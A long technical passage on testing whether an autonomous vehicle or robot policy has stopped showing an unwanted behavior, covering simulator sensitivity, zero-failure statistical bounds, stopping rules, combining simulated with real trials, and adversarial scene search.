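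Five of the six unsafe track runs (83%) came from cases that were unsafe in simulation, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of the simulator's sensitivity, the share of unsafe runs it would flag. Fremont and colleagues picked the cases by hand, and more than a third of the track runs came from cases that were unsafe in simulation, which made up only 2% of the simulations. If the track rates held for all 1,294 cases, unsafe runs from those cases would be 0.02 × 5/8, or about 1.3% of all runs. Unsafe runs from the other cases would be 0.98 × 1/15, or about 6.5%. The simulator would then have flagged only 16% of the unsafe runs.

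That figure is probably far too low, because ten of the 15 runs of safe cases used marginal cases. None of the five runs with a wide safety margin went wrong. If such cases never go wrong, the sensitivity could be close to 100%, but five clean runs are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. The sensitivity is therefore still almost completely unknown, and estimating it requires a random sample of real encounters, or at least known weights for the encounters chosen.

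### Appearance, motion, reactions and timing

Part of the difference on the track came from the equipment. A person started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so its timing varied slightly between runs. Fremont and colleagues therefore re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings from the track. They compared trajectories by their largest deviation, counting one meter the same as one second. The new simulations were still 5 to 11 units from the real run but only about 1 to 4 from one another, so the remaining gap must have had other causes.

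One possible cause is appearance. The simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one, and the camera images were synthetic. A change of sensors alone can have a large effect. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a published vehicle detector to a real vehicle with five cameras, where it scored 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the correct camera calibration. After they corrected for differences in the cameras and their timing, it scored 0.420 with the same weights. A simulator whose virtual cameras sit at the wrong height could presumably cause the same kind of failure, or hide one that the real cameras cause.

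The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. A difference like this matters most for behaviors with a narrow margin, such as stopping just short of a bus.

The track experiment couldn't show whether real people react differently from simulated ones, because the dummy followed a preset motion both in simulation and on the track. In the run that ended in a collision, the car kept inching forward while the dummy hesitated. A real pedestrian might have stepped back or waved the car through. A log-replay simulator has the same weakness, so agreement between it and a track test with scripted dummies doesn't show how the car behaves around people who respond to it.

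Timing differences between a simulation and a real car are easy to overlook. Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, and repeated runs of the same simulation gave different results even though the simulator itself was deterministic. The time between camera frames can also affect results. One detector that Zhu and colleagues tested estimates speed by dividing the change in position by the time between frames. At two frames a second, a position error of 10 centimeters becomes a speed error of 0.2 meters per second. At ten frames a second, it becomes 1 meter per second, about the speed of a slow walk. A parked school bus could then seem to be moving, and drivers no longer have to wait once the bus moves. A car running at ten frames a second could therefore leave too early, even if it waited correctly in a simulator running at two.

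How often the car replans also affects how far a simulation result can be trusted. Zhu and colleagues trained a planner further to improve a score for complete plans, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.81. But a car normally follows only the start of a plan before making a new one, so a small speed error at the start recurs with every plan. When they tested the planner with this repeated replanning inside a video model, the extra training had raised the collision rate from 4.4% to 12.2%. A simulation in which the car replans less often than it does on the road could miss much of this increase.

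### Does simulation rank robots correctly?

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether robots that do better in simulation also do better in reality. The team scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator. Nine navigation models then made the same trips in the simulator and the real room, for a total of 405 in each. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

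A large part of the problem was that Habitat let a simulated robot slide along a wall after hitting it, and some models had learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall. The original simulator would have been useless for testing whether a robot still gets stuck against walls, since no robot could get stuck in it that way.

Kadian and colleagues then turned sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best settings raised the correlation to 0.844. They chose those settings using the same nine models, so the correlation for new models would probably be lower. The best amount of movement error was zero. Real robots move imprecisely, so this suggests that the simulated errors were unrealistic and that adding plausible-looking noise can make a simulator worse.

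*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports an even larger difference for robot arms and hands. The correlation between simulated and real-robot results was −0.475 for a general simulated benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to match the real set-up. A good correlation measured with one simulator set-up, robot and group of tasks therefore can't be assumed to hold for another target behavior just because the software is the same.

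### Video models as test environments

Recent video models achieve much higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) took the first images of real runs from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on physical robots. Eight policies each controlled a robot in closed loop for 30 seconds inside a video model, starting from these images. GPT-4o scored the robot's progress from 0 to 5 based on frames from the 4,186 generated videos. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

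With a plain success rate instead of the graded score, the correlation was 0.901. Because this comes from eight policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The graded score helps because it gives partial credit for what the robot achieved before the video broke down. The video breaks down mainly during contact, when an object may fall apart or become unrecognizable.

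Partial credit makes sense for ranking policies but not for counting a target behavior. If the simulated cup dissolves as the fingers close around it, the tester can't tell whether the gripper would have closed on nothing, and has to remove the run from the exposure count. If 80 of 200 clean-looking grasps end this way, 120 exposures remain. Those 120 may also be easier, since runs with difficult contacts are more likely to break down.

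The automatic judge also introduces errors. In a check of about 100 videos, GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than a person's, and it sometimes reported success when the scene had hardly changed. Such a judge can score a failed grasp as a success and so hide the behavior.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, compared six policies on the same 90 RoboArena sessions. The success rates predicted by their video model, HF-WM, had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an average error of 2.41 percentage points. These predictions were very close, but the test was open-loop. HF-WM received the first image of each session and the actions the policy had taken there, so the policy never had to act on a generated image. A tester can't get those actions for a newly retrained policy until it has run on a real robot, and by then the real outcome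 is known.

Tu and colleagues' results on failed runs are more directly relevant. Robot recordings mostly show successful attempts, so video models are trained on few failures. The team used another network to infer the robot's actions from each generated video, then compared them with the actions the video was supposed to show. OSCAR, the best model other than HF-WM on this measure, had an error of 0.445 on successful runs and 0.712 on failed ones. The team attributes this to the models drifting toward outcomes that look like success. Even an early version of HF-WM left a cup hanging in the air after the gripper opened. Further training on deliberately altered actions largely removed the difference for HF-WM, whose errors were then 0.328 on successful runs and 0.336 on failed ones.

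A drift toward success is the worst kind of error for certifying that a behavior is gone, because it makes a faulty policy look repaired. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, in a video model and on a real robot, using 20 matched starting positions per task. The scores correlated strongly in all four tasks, but in three of them the policies tended to score slightly higher in the video model, which a drift toward success may explain. The starting positions came from the range of situations on which the video model had trained, so the bias could be larger in unusual scenes, where a leftover behavior is perhaps most likely.

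Small errors in a simulation can also build up over a long run. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 324,000 short generated segments from entries to a public competition and joined them into full robot runs of about 20 to 30 segments. People then judged whether each run ended the way the real one had. The accumulated errors could change the verdict on the policy, even when the first seconds looked convincing.

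Common measures of video quality didn't always help identify the reliable models. Two measures of scene stability correlated negatively with the human judgments, at −0.42 and −0.45, because a frozen video scores well on them. A frozen video also contains no empty grasps, so a tester has to check that the robot in the video carries out the policy's actions. A general AI model's ratings of physical contact also correlated negatively with the human judgments, at −0.11. An AI judge that Ma and colleagues trained on human scores did much better, matching them exactly in 88% of more than 5,000 videos. That is probably accurate enough to compare video models. But if a behavior occurs in one run in a thousand, even a small share of wrong labels would outnumber the real cases, so people need to check the runs that the judge flags and a sample of those it doesn't.

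### From a simulated rate to a real one

These correlations don't measure sensitivity, the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces. If a simulator reproduces exactly one in five of every policy's failures and adds no false ones, policies that fail in 10%, 20% and 40% of real runs will fail in 2%, 4% and 8% of simulated ones. The correlation between the real and simulated failure rates is then 1, even though the simulator misses 80% of the failures.

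A simulator can match the real success rate and still miss many real failures, because false alarms can offset the missed ones. Suppose a policy fails in 30 of 90 real sessions and in 30 of the 90 simulated copies, but only 20 sessions fail in both. The success rates are the same, but the simulator reproduces only 20 of the 30 real failures, a sensitivity of 67%. The tester has to compare outcomes session by session to find this.

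The correction itself is short. Let B mean that the behavior occurs when the policy meets a scene in reality, and let S mean that it occurs when the policy meets the same scene in simulation. The sensitivity is s = P(S | B). The simulated rate includes every real occurrence that the simulator reproduces, plus any false alarms, so

> P(S) ≥ P(S and B) = s × P(B)

and dividing by s gives

> real rate ≤ simulated rate ÷ sensitivity

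False alarms loosen this bound but don't invalidate it. If clean simulations establish a simulated rate below 0.1% per encounter and the sensitivity is 60%, the real rate is below 0.1% ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17%. This assumes that the simulated scenes occur in the same proportions as real ones and that the sensitivity applies to the policy under test.

By the same inequality, s can't exceed the simulated failure rate divided by the real one, so a simulator that underestimates the failure rate must be missing some real failures. If a policy fails in 20% of real runs and 15% of simulated ones, the sensitivity is at most 75%, and it may be much lower if some of the simulated failures are false alarms.

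Testers can estimate the sensitivity by recreating known real failures in simulation, but a handful of failures gives only a rough estimate. If the sensitivity were s, the chance of reproducing 10 out of 10 independent failures would be s¹⁰, which is below 5% when s is less than 0.74. Reproducing all ten therefore shows only that the sensitivity is above 74%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is above 90% takes 29 failures, all reproduced. If the 60% in the example came from reproducing six failures out of ten, the tester could be confident only that the sensitivity is above about 30%, and the bound on the real rate would rise from 0.17% to 0.33%.

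The simulated rate and the sensitivity are both uncertain. If the bound on each holds with 95% confidence, the two may hold together with only 90%. To keep 95% overall, the tester can require 97.5% for each. Ten reproduced failures then show a sensitivity above 69%, and the clean runs that limited the simulated rate to 0.1% now limit it to about 0.12%. The resulting bound on the real rate is 0.18%.

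The reasoning above assumes that the known failures are a random sample of all real failures. But they are usually the ones someone noticed, such as a car driving past a bus in daylight in front of a camera. Less obvious failures may also be harder to simulate.

### Are the remaining failures as easy to reproduce?

A more serious weakness of the correction is that testers measure sensitivity on the old policy's failures, because those are the ones they have, and then apply it to the failures the new policy still has. This is valid only if the fix removed equal proportions of the failures the simulator can reproduce and those it can't. That is doubtful, because engineers commonly use the same simulator to develop the fix.

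Suppose the old policy wrongly passes 100 buses in every 100,000 encounters, and the simulator reproduces 60 of these failures. Engineers then change the policy until the simulations look nearly clean. Their changes remove 57 of the 60 failures that the simulator reproduces, but only 10 of the 40 that it doesn't.

| | Reproducible | Not reproducible | Total | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
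| New policy | 3 | 30 | 33 | 9% |

The simulator now shows 3 failures per 100,000 encounters. Dividing by the old sensitivity gives an estimate of 5, but the true rate is 33. If the engineers had continued until the simulator showed no failures, its sensitivity to any remaining failures would be zero.

The causes of failure on the test track suggest how this could happen. Fremont and colleagues traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, where the car switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. One came from a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. In the run with the collision, the car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. If engineers had fixed only the planning fault, detection failures would have accounted for one of the two remaining unsafe runs, up from one of six, and detection in simulation depends directly on how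 well the simulator imitates the sensors.

One way to check the assumption is to use the company's own history. Engineers have usually fixed the same policy several times, and some failures appeared on the road after each fix. A tester can recreate these failures in the simulator, using the software version that produced each one, and count how many recur. This measures the simulator's sensitivity to failures that survived a fix, which is the figure to use in the correction.

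The other way is to withhold some known failures from the engineers and sort them by whether the simulator reproduces them with the old policy. The tester then runs the new policy through both groups on a track. If it passes the bus in 1 of 20 reproducible scenes and 8 of 20 irreproducible ones, the fix worked better on failures the simulator could reproduce, and the old sensitivity is too high. The tester should also run the old policy through the same track scenes as a control, because a track can't recreate every scene, and a failure that depended on unusual light may not return even with the old policy.

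If neither check is possible, the tester can still calculate the minimum sensitivity needed for the result to be acceptable. With a simulated limit of 0.1% and a required real limit of 0.5%, the claim fails if the sensitivity is below 20%. Someone then has to argue that the sensitivity for the remaining failures is at least 20%.

### A positive control in practice

For the school bus, a positive control starts with real encounters in which the old policy passed a signalling bus. The tester rebuilds each one in the simulator, starts the car several seconds before the mistake, and lets the old policy drive. The software version, camera positions, frame rate and controller should match those of the real car. Before running the new policy, the tester should also inspect the simulated camera images. A vehicle detector can check automatically whether they show the vehicles the simulator placed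 in the scene, as Wong and colleagues do to score their generated images. For this behavior, the check has to include the bus's stop arm.

The tester must decide in advance what counts as reproducing a failure. Small changes to a scene's starting conditions can decide the outcome, so it makes sense to run each scene perhaps 20 times with slight variations. If a failure counts as reproduced when at least one of the 20 runs shows it, the simulated rate for the new policy must be the share of scenes in which at least one of 20 runs shows the behavior. Using the 20-run rule for the sensitivity but a single run per scene for the rate would make the bound too low.

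The control should also include encounters in which the old policy stopped correctly. If the simulator doesn't draw the stop arm, the old policy may pass every bus, reproducing every known failure for the wrong reason. The added encounters would reveal the fault, because the old policy would also pass buses it had stopped for in the real world.

When the simulator doesn't reproduce a failure, the tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the old policy makes the mistake on the recorded images but not on the rendered ones, the simulator's rendering is probably the cause. If adding the real car's processing delays brings the mistake back, the cause is timing. Zhu and colleagues used this approach to find why their detector failed on the new vehicle. Engineers can then repair the simulator, but they should measure its sensitivity on failures that they didn't use for the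 repair. Otherwise the measurement will be too optimistic, as Kadian and colleagues' tuned correlation probably was.

Failures that the simulator still can't reproduce should be tested on the track with the new policy, because more simulated runs won't reveal them. Track time is scarce. In the pedestrian tests, about eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half day on some 25 runs. Using those runs for scenes that the simulator already reproduces would mostly repeat what the tester knows.

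## How many clean trials are enough to bound how often the behavior occurs?

About 300 clean trials are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the behavior occurs on fewer than 1% of exposures. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures hold only if the trials are independent, resemble the exposures the policy will meet in use, all test the same version of the policy, and follow a stopping rule chosen in advance. Simulation can replace some real trials for estimating an average score, but it helps much less when the behavior appears in neither the real nor the simulated trials.

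### Zero events in n trials

Let p be the probability that the policy shows the target behavior on one exposure. If exposures are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, so a long clean record makes a high p implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
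>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95% confidence level describes how reliably the test catches a policy with a true rate of 1% or more. Such a policy gets through 299 trials without an event at most 5% of the time. A policy that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

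Tests on physical robots are usually small. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations of robot arms typically use 10 to 60 trials, and even 60 clean trials only bound the rate below 4.9% at 95% confidence. A behavior that occurs on 2% of exposures has about a 13% chance of never appearing in 100 trials (0.98^100). If eight teams each ran 100 trials of such a policy, at least one would probably report that the behavior was gone.

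Even a low bound can allow many violations in a large fleet. If the fleet meets 500 stopped school buses a day, a 1% bound allows five violations a day, and a 0.1% bound allows one every two days. In a 180-day school year, the fleet has 90,000 encounters. To show that the fleet averages less than one violation per school year, the tester needs about 270,000 clean encounters, or three school years of the whole fleet's driving.

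### Exposures instead of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars, with each mile as a trial. Crashes were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. A fleet that really was 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement.

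Fleets have grown since then. According to NHTSA, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years.

Miles are a reasonable unit for deaths, because a fatal crash can happen on almost any mile. A school bus violation can happen only when a car meets a stopped bus, so the same mileage can support very different bounds per encounter. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a violation, which bounds the rate at three per million miles. If the cars met 1,000 stopped buses, the bound is 0.3% per encounter. If they drove mostly on highways and met only 20, it is 14%. The bound per mile is the same in both cases, but it would not carry over to a city with more school buses.

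A large fleet can accumulate exposures quickly. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). At 2,000 a week, the fleet would have 299 encounters within one school day and 2,995 in a week and a half. It is harder to get that many before release, when a failure doesn't yet put children at risk.

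The bound also applies only to the average rate over the mix of encounters in the test. If 15 of the 299 encounters took place in the dark, the rate in the dark could still be as high as 18%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 clean trials in the dark.

### Runs of the same scene

Testers often run each simulated scene many times with small variations, which produces impressive totals. But runs of the same scene tend to succeed or fail together. The within-scene correlation r measures this. It is 0 if runs of one scene are no more alike than runs of different scenes, and 1 if every run of a scene ends the same way. For m scenes with k runs each, the equivalent number of independent runs is

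> mk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 100 scenes, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194, independent runs. A clean result therefore limits the rate to about 1.5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would give. Adding more repeats barely helps, because five runs per scene are already equivalent to about 167 independent runs, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 200. Running 300 different scenes once each gives a tighter limit than running 100 scenes 30 times, with a tenth of the computation.

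The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is only approximate for a clean record. Suppose a few scenes trigger the behavior in half of their runs and the others never do, which makes the correlation about 0.5. The behavior will almost certainly appear at least once in thirty runs of a triggering scene, so 100 clean scenes limit the share of such scenes to about 3%. The limit on the overall rate is half of that, again about 1.5%. But if failure rates vary more smoothly between scenes, the beta-binomial, a common model, gives a limit of about 0.75% with the same correlation.

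A clean record can't show the correlation either, because it contains no failures that could cluster. The tester can estimate the correlation from the old policy's failures, although the new policy's failures may cluster differently.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if the tester has some doubt about independence, confidence in the bound eventually falls as a record without failures gets longer, whereas it can keep growing if there are a few isolated failures. This is probably because a record without failures also fits a system whose runs are strongly correlated, in which case each success adds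 little evidence. Isolated failures make such correlation less plausible.

### Deciding when to stop

The zero-event bound assumes that the tester chose the number of trials before starting. Stopping at the first event is harmless because the policy has already failed the test, but running more trials after that is a problem if the original plan didn't allow for it.

Used alone, a plan that requires 299 clean trials passes a policy with a true rate of 1% no more than 5% of the time, and so does a plan that allows one event in 473 trials. But a tester who starts with the first plan and switches to the second after seeing one event gives the policy two chances, and such a policy then passes 7.6% of the time. A further extension, to 628 trials with two events allowed, raises this to 9.3%. Restarting the count after each event is worse, because a tester who continues until 299 trials in a row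 are clean will eventually pass any policy that doesn't fail every time. With a true rate of 1%, this takes about 1,900 trials on average.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a method that lets the tester check the results after every trial and stop at any time. Each candidate rate is assigned an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets against that rate on every trial, at odds that would be fair if it were the true rate. If it is, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the tester can rule out a candidate rate once its gambler has 20 dollars.

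For a candidate rate of 1%, if the gambler stakes everything on each trial being clean, every clean trial multiplies the money by 1/0.99. The total passes 20 dollars after 299 clean trials, the same number as in the fixed test, but a single event leaves the gambler with nothing. If the gambler stakes half each time, reaching 20 dollars takes 595 clean trials. An event then loses half of the money, and 138 more clean trials win it back. Staking half therefore lets the tester continue after an event without weakening the guarantee, but requires about twice as many trials if no event occurs.

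### Fixing and retesting

When a test reveals the behavior, engineers usually change the policy and test it again. If they rerun the same scenes, the result no longer estimates the rate in use. Suppose a policy fails on 2% of exposures, including six of the 300 scenes in a test. Engineers retrain it on those six until it passes all 300. If the policy has learned only how to handle those six, it still fails on almost 2% of other exposures. To get a new bound, the engineers have to test the policy on scenes they haven't used.

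Testing successive versions makes a lucky pass more likely, even if each version faces new scenes. If ten versions all have a true rate of 1% and each faces 299 fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep that chance at 5%, the tester can require 99.5% confidence for each version, which takes 528 clean trials. Anyone relying on a clean result therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed the same test.

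### What earlier evidence is worth after an update

Strictly, the count of clean trials goes back to zero whenever the software changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the tests behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, for example, its cars began moving off too early at school buses only with the release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Clean encounters before that date came from software that behaved differently.

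Frequent software updates therefore limit how low a rate road driving can establish. If a fleet encounters school buses 2,500 times a week and gets new software every week, its driving cannot show that any one version's rate is below about 0.12%.

Ignoring all earlier evidence may be too strict, since many updates change very little. Bayesian methods can use that evidence. The tester starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rates before the test, and revises it using the results. When there are no failures, the bound depends heavily on the prior. After 299 clean trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an upper bound of 1.0%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.64%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that assuming a complete prior in such cases risks "dangerously unsound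 reasoning".

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the tester, who states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion. Suppose the tester is 90% sure before testing that the new version's rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to show that it is at most 1%. The least favorable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most 1% is

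> 0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

This reaches 95% confidence after 83 clean trials, compared with 299 for the standard test. But if the tester is only 50% sure beforehand, it takes 326.

Evidence from the old version can support the starting belief. Suppose the tester is 95% sure that the old version's rate was at most 0.1%, and 90% sure that the update didn't make it worse. The probability that both are true is then at least 85%, and 134 clean trials are enough. The 90% is the weak point because it rests on an engineering judgment about what the update can affect. A judgment that Waymo's August 2025 update couldn't affect behavior at school buses would have been wrong.

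*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the chance that the next m encounters will all be clean, which may be closer to what a fleet operator wants to know. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.01% and then sees 2,995 clean trials. By the paper's formula, the chance that the next 500 encounters are also clean is at least about 94.5%. The prior that gives this lower bound puts the other 10% at a rate of about 0.04%. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a much lower one would cause few future events. A prior that is cautious for one claim may therefore not be cautious for another.

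### Replacing some real trials with simulation

Running 299 trials on a physical robot can take weeks. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a small number of real trials with many simulated ones in a method called SureSim. They test the policy in simulation on many situations and repeat a random selection of them on the real robot. The estimate is

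> average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) on the paired trials

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many predictions with a few real measurements. Here the predictions are simulated runs, and the difference between the real and simulated rates in paired trials is used to correct the simulator's bias. For example, suppose a policy shows the target behavior in 10% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it shows the behavior in 16% of the real runs and 12% of the simulated ones. The estimated real rate is 10% plus the difference of 4 percentage points, or 14%.

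With n pairs and N additional simulations, the variance of the estimate is

> Var(real − simulated) / n + Var(simulated) / N

More simulation reduces only the second term, so no amount of it makes the method better than real trials alone unless the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a photograph and added hundreds to thousands of simulated trials with other objects. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was π0, a VLA they had trained further on seven objects. Each comparison used 60 pairs and a 90% confidence level.

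| Policy | Average real score | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Savings of a quarter are useful but modest, and getting them required the team to average the results from 20 slightly different simulated starts for each real one, because tiny changes in an object's position can change the outcome. The policy in the last row is the closest to one that has stopped a behavior, since the robot nearly always succeeded. The simulator did not predict its few failures, so adding simulated results only added noise.

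Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method called control variates, which adjusts how much the simulator counts:

> average of (real score − β × simulated score) on the paired trials + β × average simulated score in the other runs

Setting β to 1 gives essentially SureSim's formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. With n pairs, k additional simulations and the best choice of β, the variance is that of n real trials alone multiplied by

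> 1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of real trials needed by 81%, while a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9%.

Simulation can greatly reduce the number of real drives needed when it reconstructs the same drives. Luo and colleagues estimated how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real drives paired with simulations and 781 additional simulations. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9, and real driving alone would have required 807 drives for the same precision. When they measured how closely a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation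 to 0.62, and 145 pairs could then replace 200 real trials.

Static test scores can reduce the number of closed-loop runs needed, as long as some scenes go through both tests. On nuPlan, Luo and colleagues used open-loop scores to help estimate the average closed-loop deviation from the recorded path in scenes near long vehicles. With 1,669 additional open-loop results, 350 closed-loop runs gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop runs alone.

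Control variates can also produce intervals that are too narrow, because the method estimates the variance from the pairs, and with few pairs that estimate may be too low. In Badithela and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the control-variate intervals missed the true value too often as the number of simulations grew. SureSim's guarantee holds for small samples too.

### When both records are clean

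Suppose a retrained policy shows no event in 50 real trials, in simulated copies of those trials, or in 100,000 further simulations. Every score is zero, so the differences between real and simulated scores have zero variance, and the formulas give a rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. Fifty real trials can't establish that. The correlation between real and simulated scores is also undefined, because neither score varies.

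A valid bound has to allow for events that the simulator doesn't reproduce:

> real rate ≤ simulated rate + P(event in reality but not in simulation)

The 100,000 clean simulations limit the first term to about 0.003%. Only the paired trials test the second term, and 50 clean pairs limit it to 5.8%. The 50 real trials would give the same bound without a simulator, and another million simulations wouldn't change it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) makes the more general point that repeating simulations reduces sampling uncertainty but doesn't remove systematic modelling errors.

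Chen and Weng's betting method has the same limit. It uses a set of simulators only to choose the stakes, so its guarantee holds even if all the simulators are wrong. In their comparisons, it made the intervals about half as wide on average. But when every real trial is clean, the best possible bet is to stake everything on the next one being clean too. This gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which even a perfect simulator can't lower in this method.

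The gain is also small when a few events remain. For a rare yes/no event, ρ² is approximately the share of real events that the simulator reproduces times the share of simulated events that also happen in reality. If both shares are 60%, ρ² is 0.36, so even unlimited simulation saves at most 36% of the real trials.

Two simulators can produce the same result in most scenarios and still share few failures. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple driving simulator with a more detailed one. Their results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but both showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. At most about a quarter of either simulator's failures also occurred in the other. A simulator that matched reality no better than this would save almost no real trials.

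A tester can get more from clean runs by measuring how close each one came to a violation, such as how far from the bus the car stopped. These distances vary even when every run is clean, so simulated and real values can correlate strongly. But an average stopping distance of three meters from the bus doesn't bound how often the car fails to stop. Control variates estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to later work. *X4Val* (2026), which extends the approach to simulations without a matching real trial, also leaves those measures to later work. Importance sampling, which runs dangerous scenes more often and corrects for the oversampling, can find rare events in fewer runs, but in simulation it finds only events that the simulator can reproduce.

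Clean simulations can lower the bound if the tester has separate evidence of the simulator's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 60%, 4,992 clean simulations give the same 0.1% bound on the real rate as 2,995 clean real trials, if the sensitivity is still 60% after the fix.

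## What does adversarial scene search find, and what does an unsuccessful search show?

Adversarial scene search finds individual scenes in which a policy still shows the target behavior. One such scene, if realistic, disproves the claim that the behavior is gone, but it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the behavior may remain in scenes that the search didn't test or couldn't create.

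### The search loop

The tester describes a scene by a list of numbers x, the scene's parameters. For the school bus, these might be the car's speed, its distance from the bus when the stop arm begins to extend, the height of the sun, and the position of a truck in the next lane. The tester also needs a score c(x) for how close the policy came to the target behavior. One option is the distance between the car's stopping point and the back of the bus, with a negative value if the car drives past. The search then repeats four steps:

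1. Propose one or more scenes.
2. Run the policy in each scene in a simulator.
3. Compute the scores.
4. Use the scores to propose new scenes, and stop when a score is negative or the budget runs out.

Adversarial search uses near misses to choose the next scene to test, while random sampling does not. Suppose the car stops 5 meters short of the bus in ordinary daylight, 3 meters short in low sun, and 1 meter short in low sun when the stop arm extends late. None of these runs is a violation, but the shrinking distance suggests testing a scene where the arm extends even later.

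The score affects which failures the search finds. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, scored highway scenes by the time left before a collision, measured from the center of the tested car. Sideswipes score lower than front or rear collisions, so the scenes rated dangerous included many sideswipes. A tester who used the same score for the school bus would mostly find collisions and could miss a car that drives past the bus in an empty lane.

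Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. If a retrained car passes a bus only when three vehicles cut in at once under a setting sun, finding that scene completes the first task, but the scene is so rare that it adds almost nothing to the probability of failure.

### How the methods propose new scenes

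Black-box optimization uses only the scores. A popular algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of scenes from a bell-shaped distribution, picks those with the lowest scores, moves and stretches the distribution toward them, and draws the next batch. *Eva-VLA* (2025) used it on a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, varying object positions, lighting, and patches added to the scene. All three kinds of change could make the arm fail its task. A tester looking for empty grasps would need a different score, such as the distance between the fingers and the object when the gripper closes.

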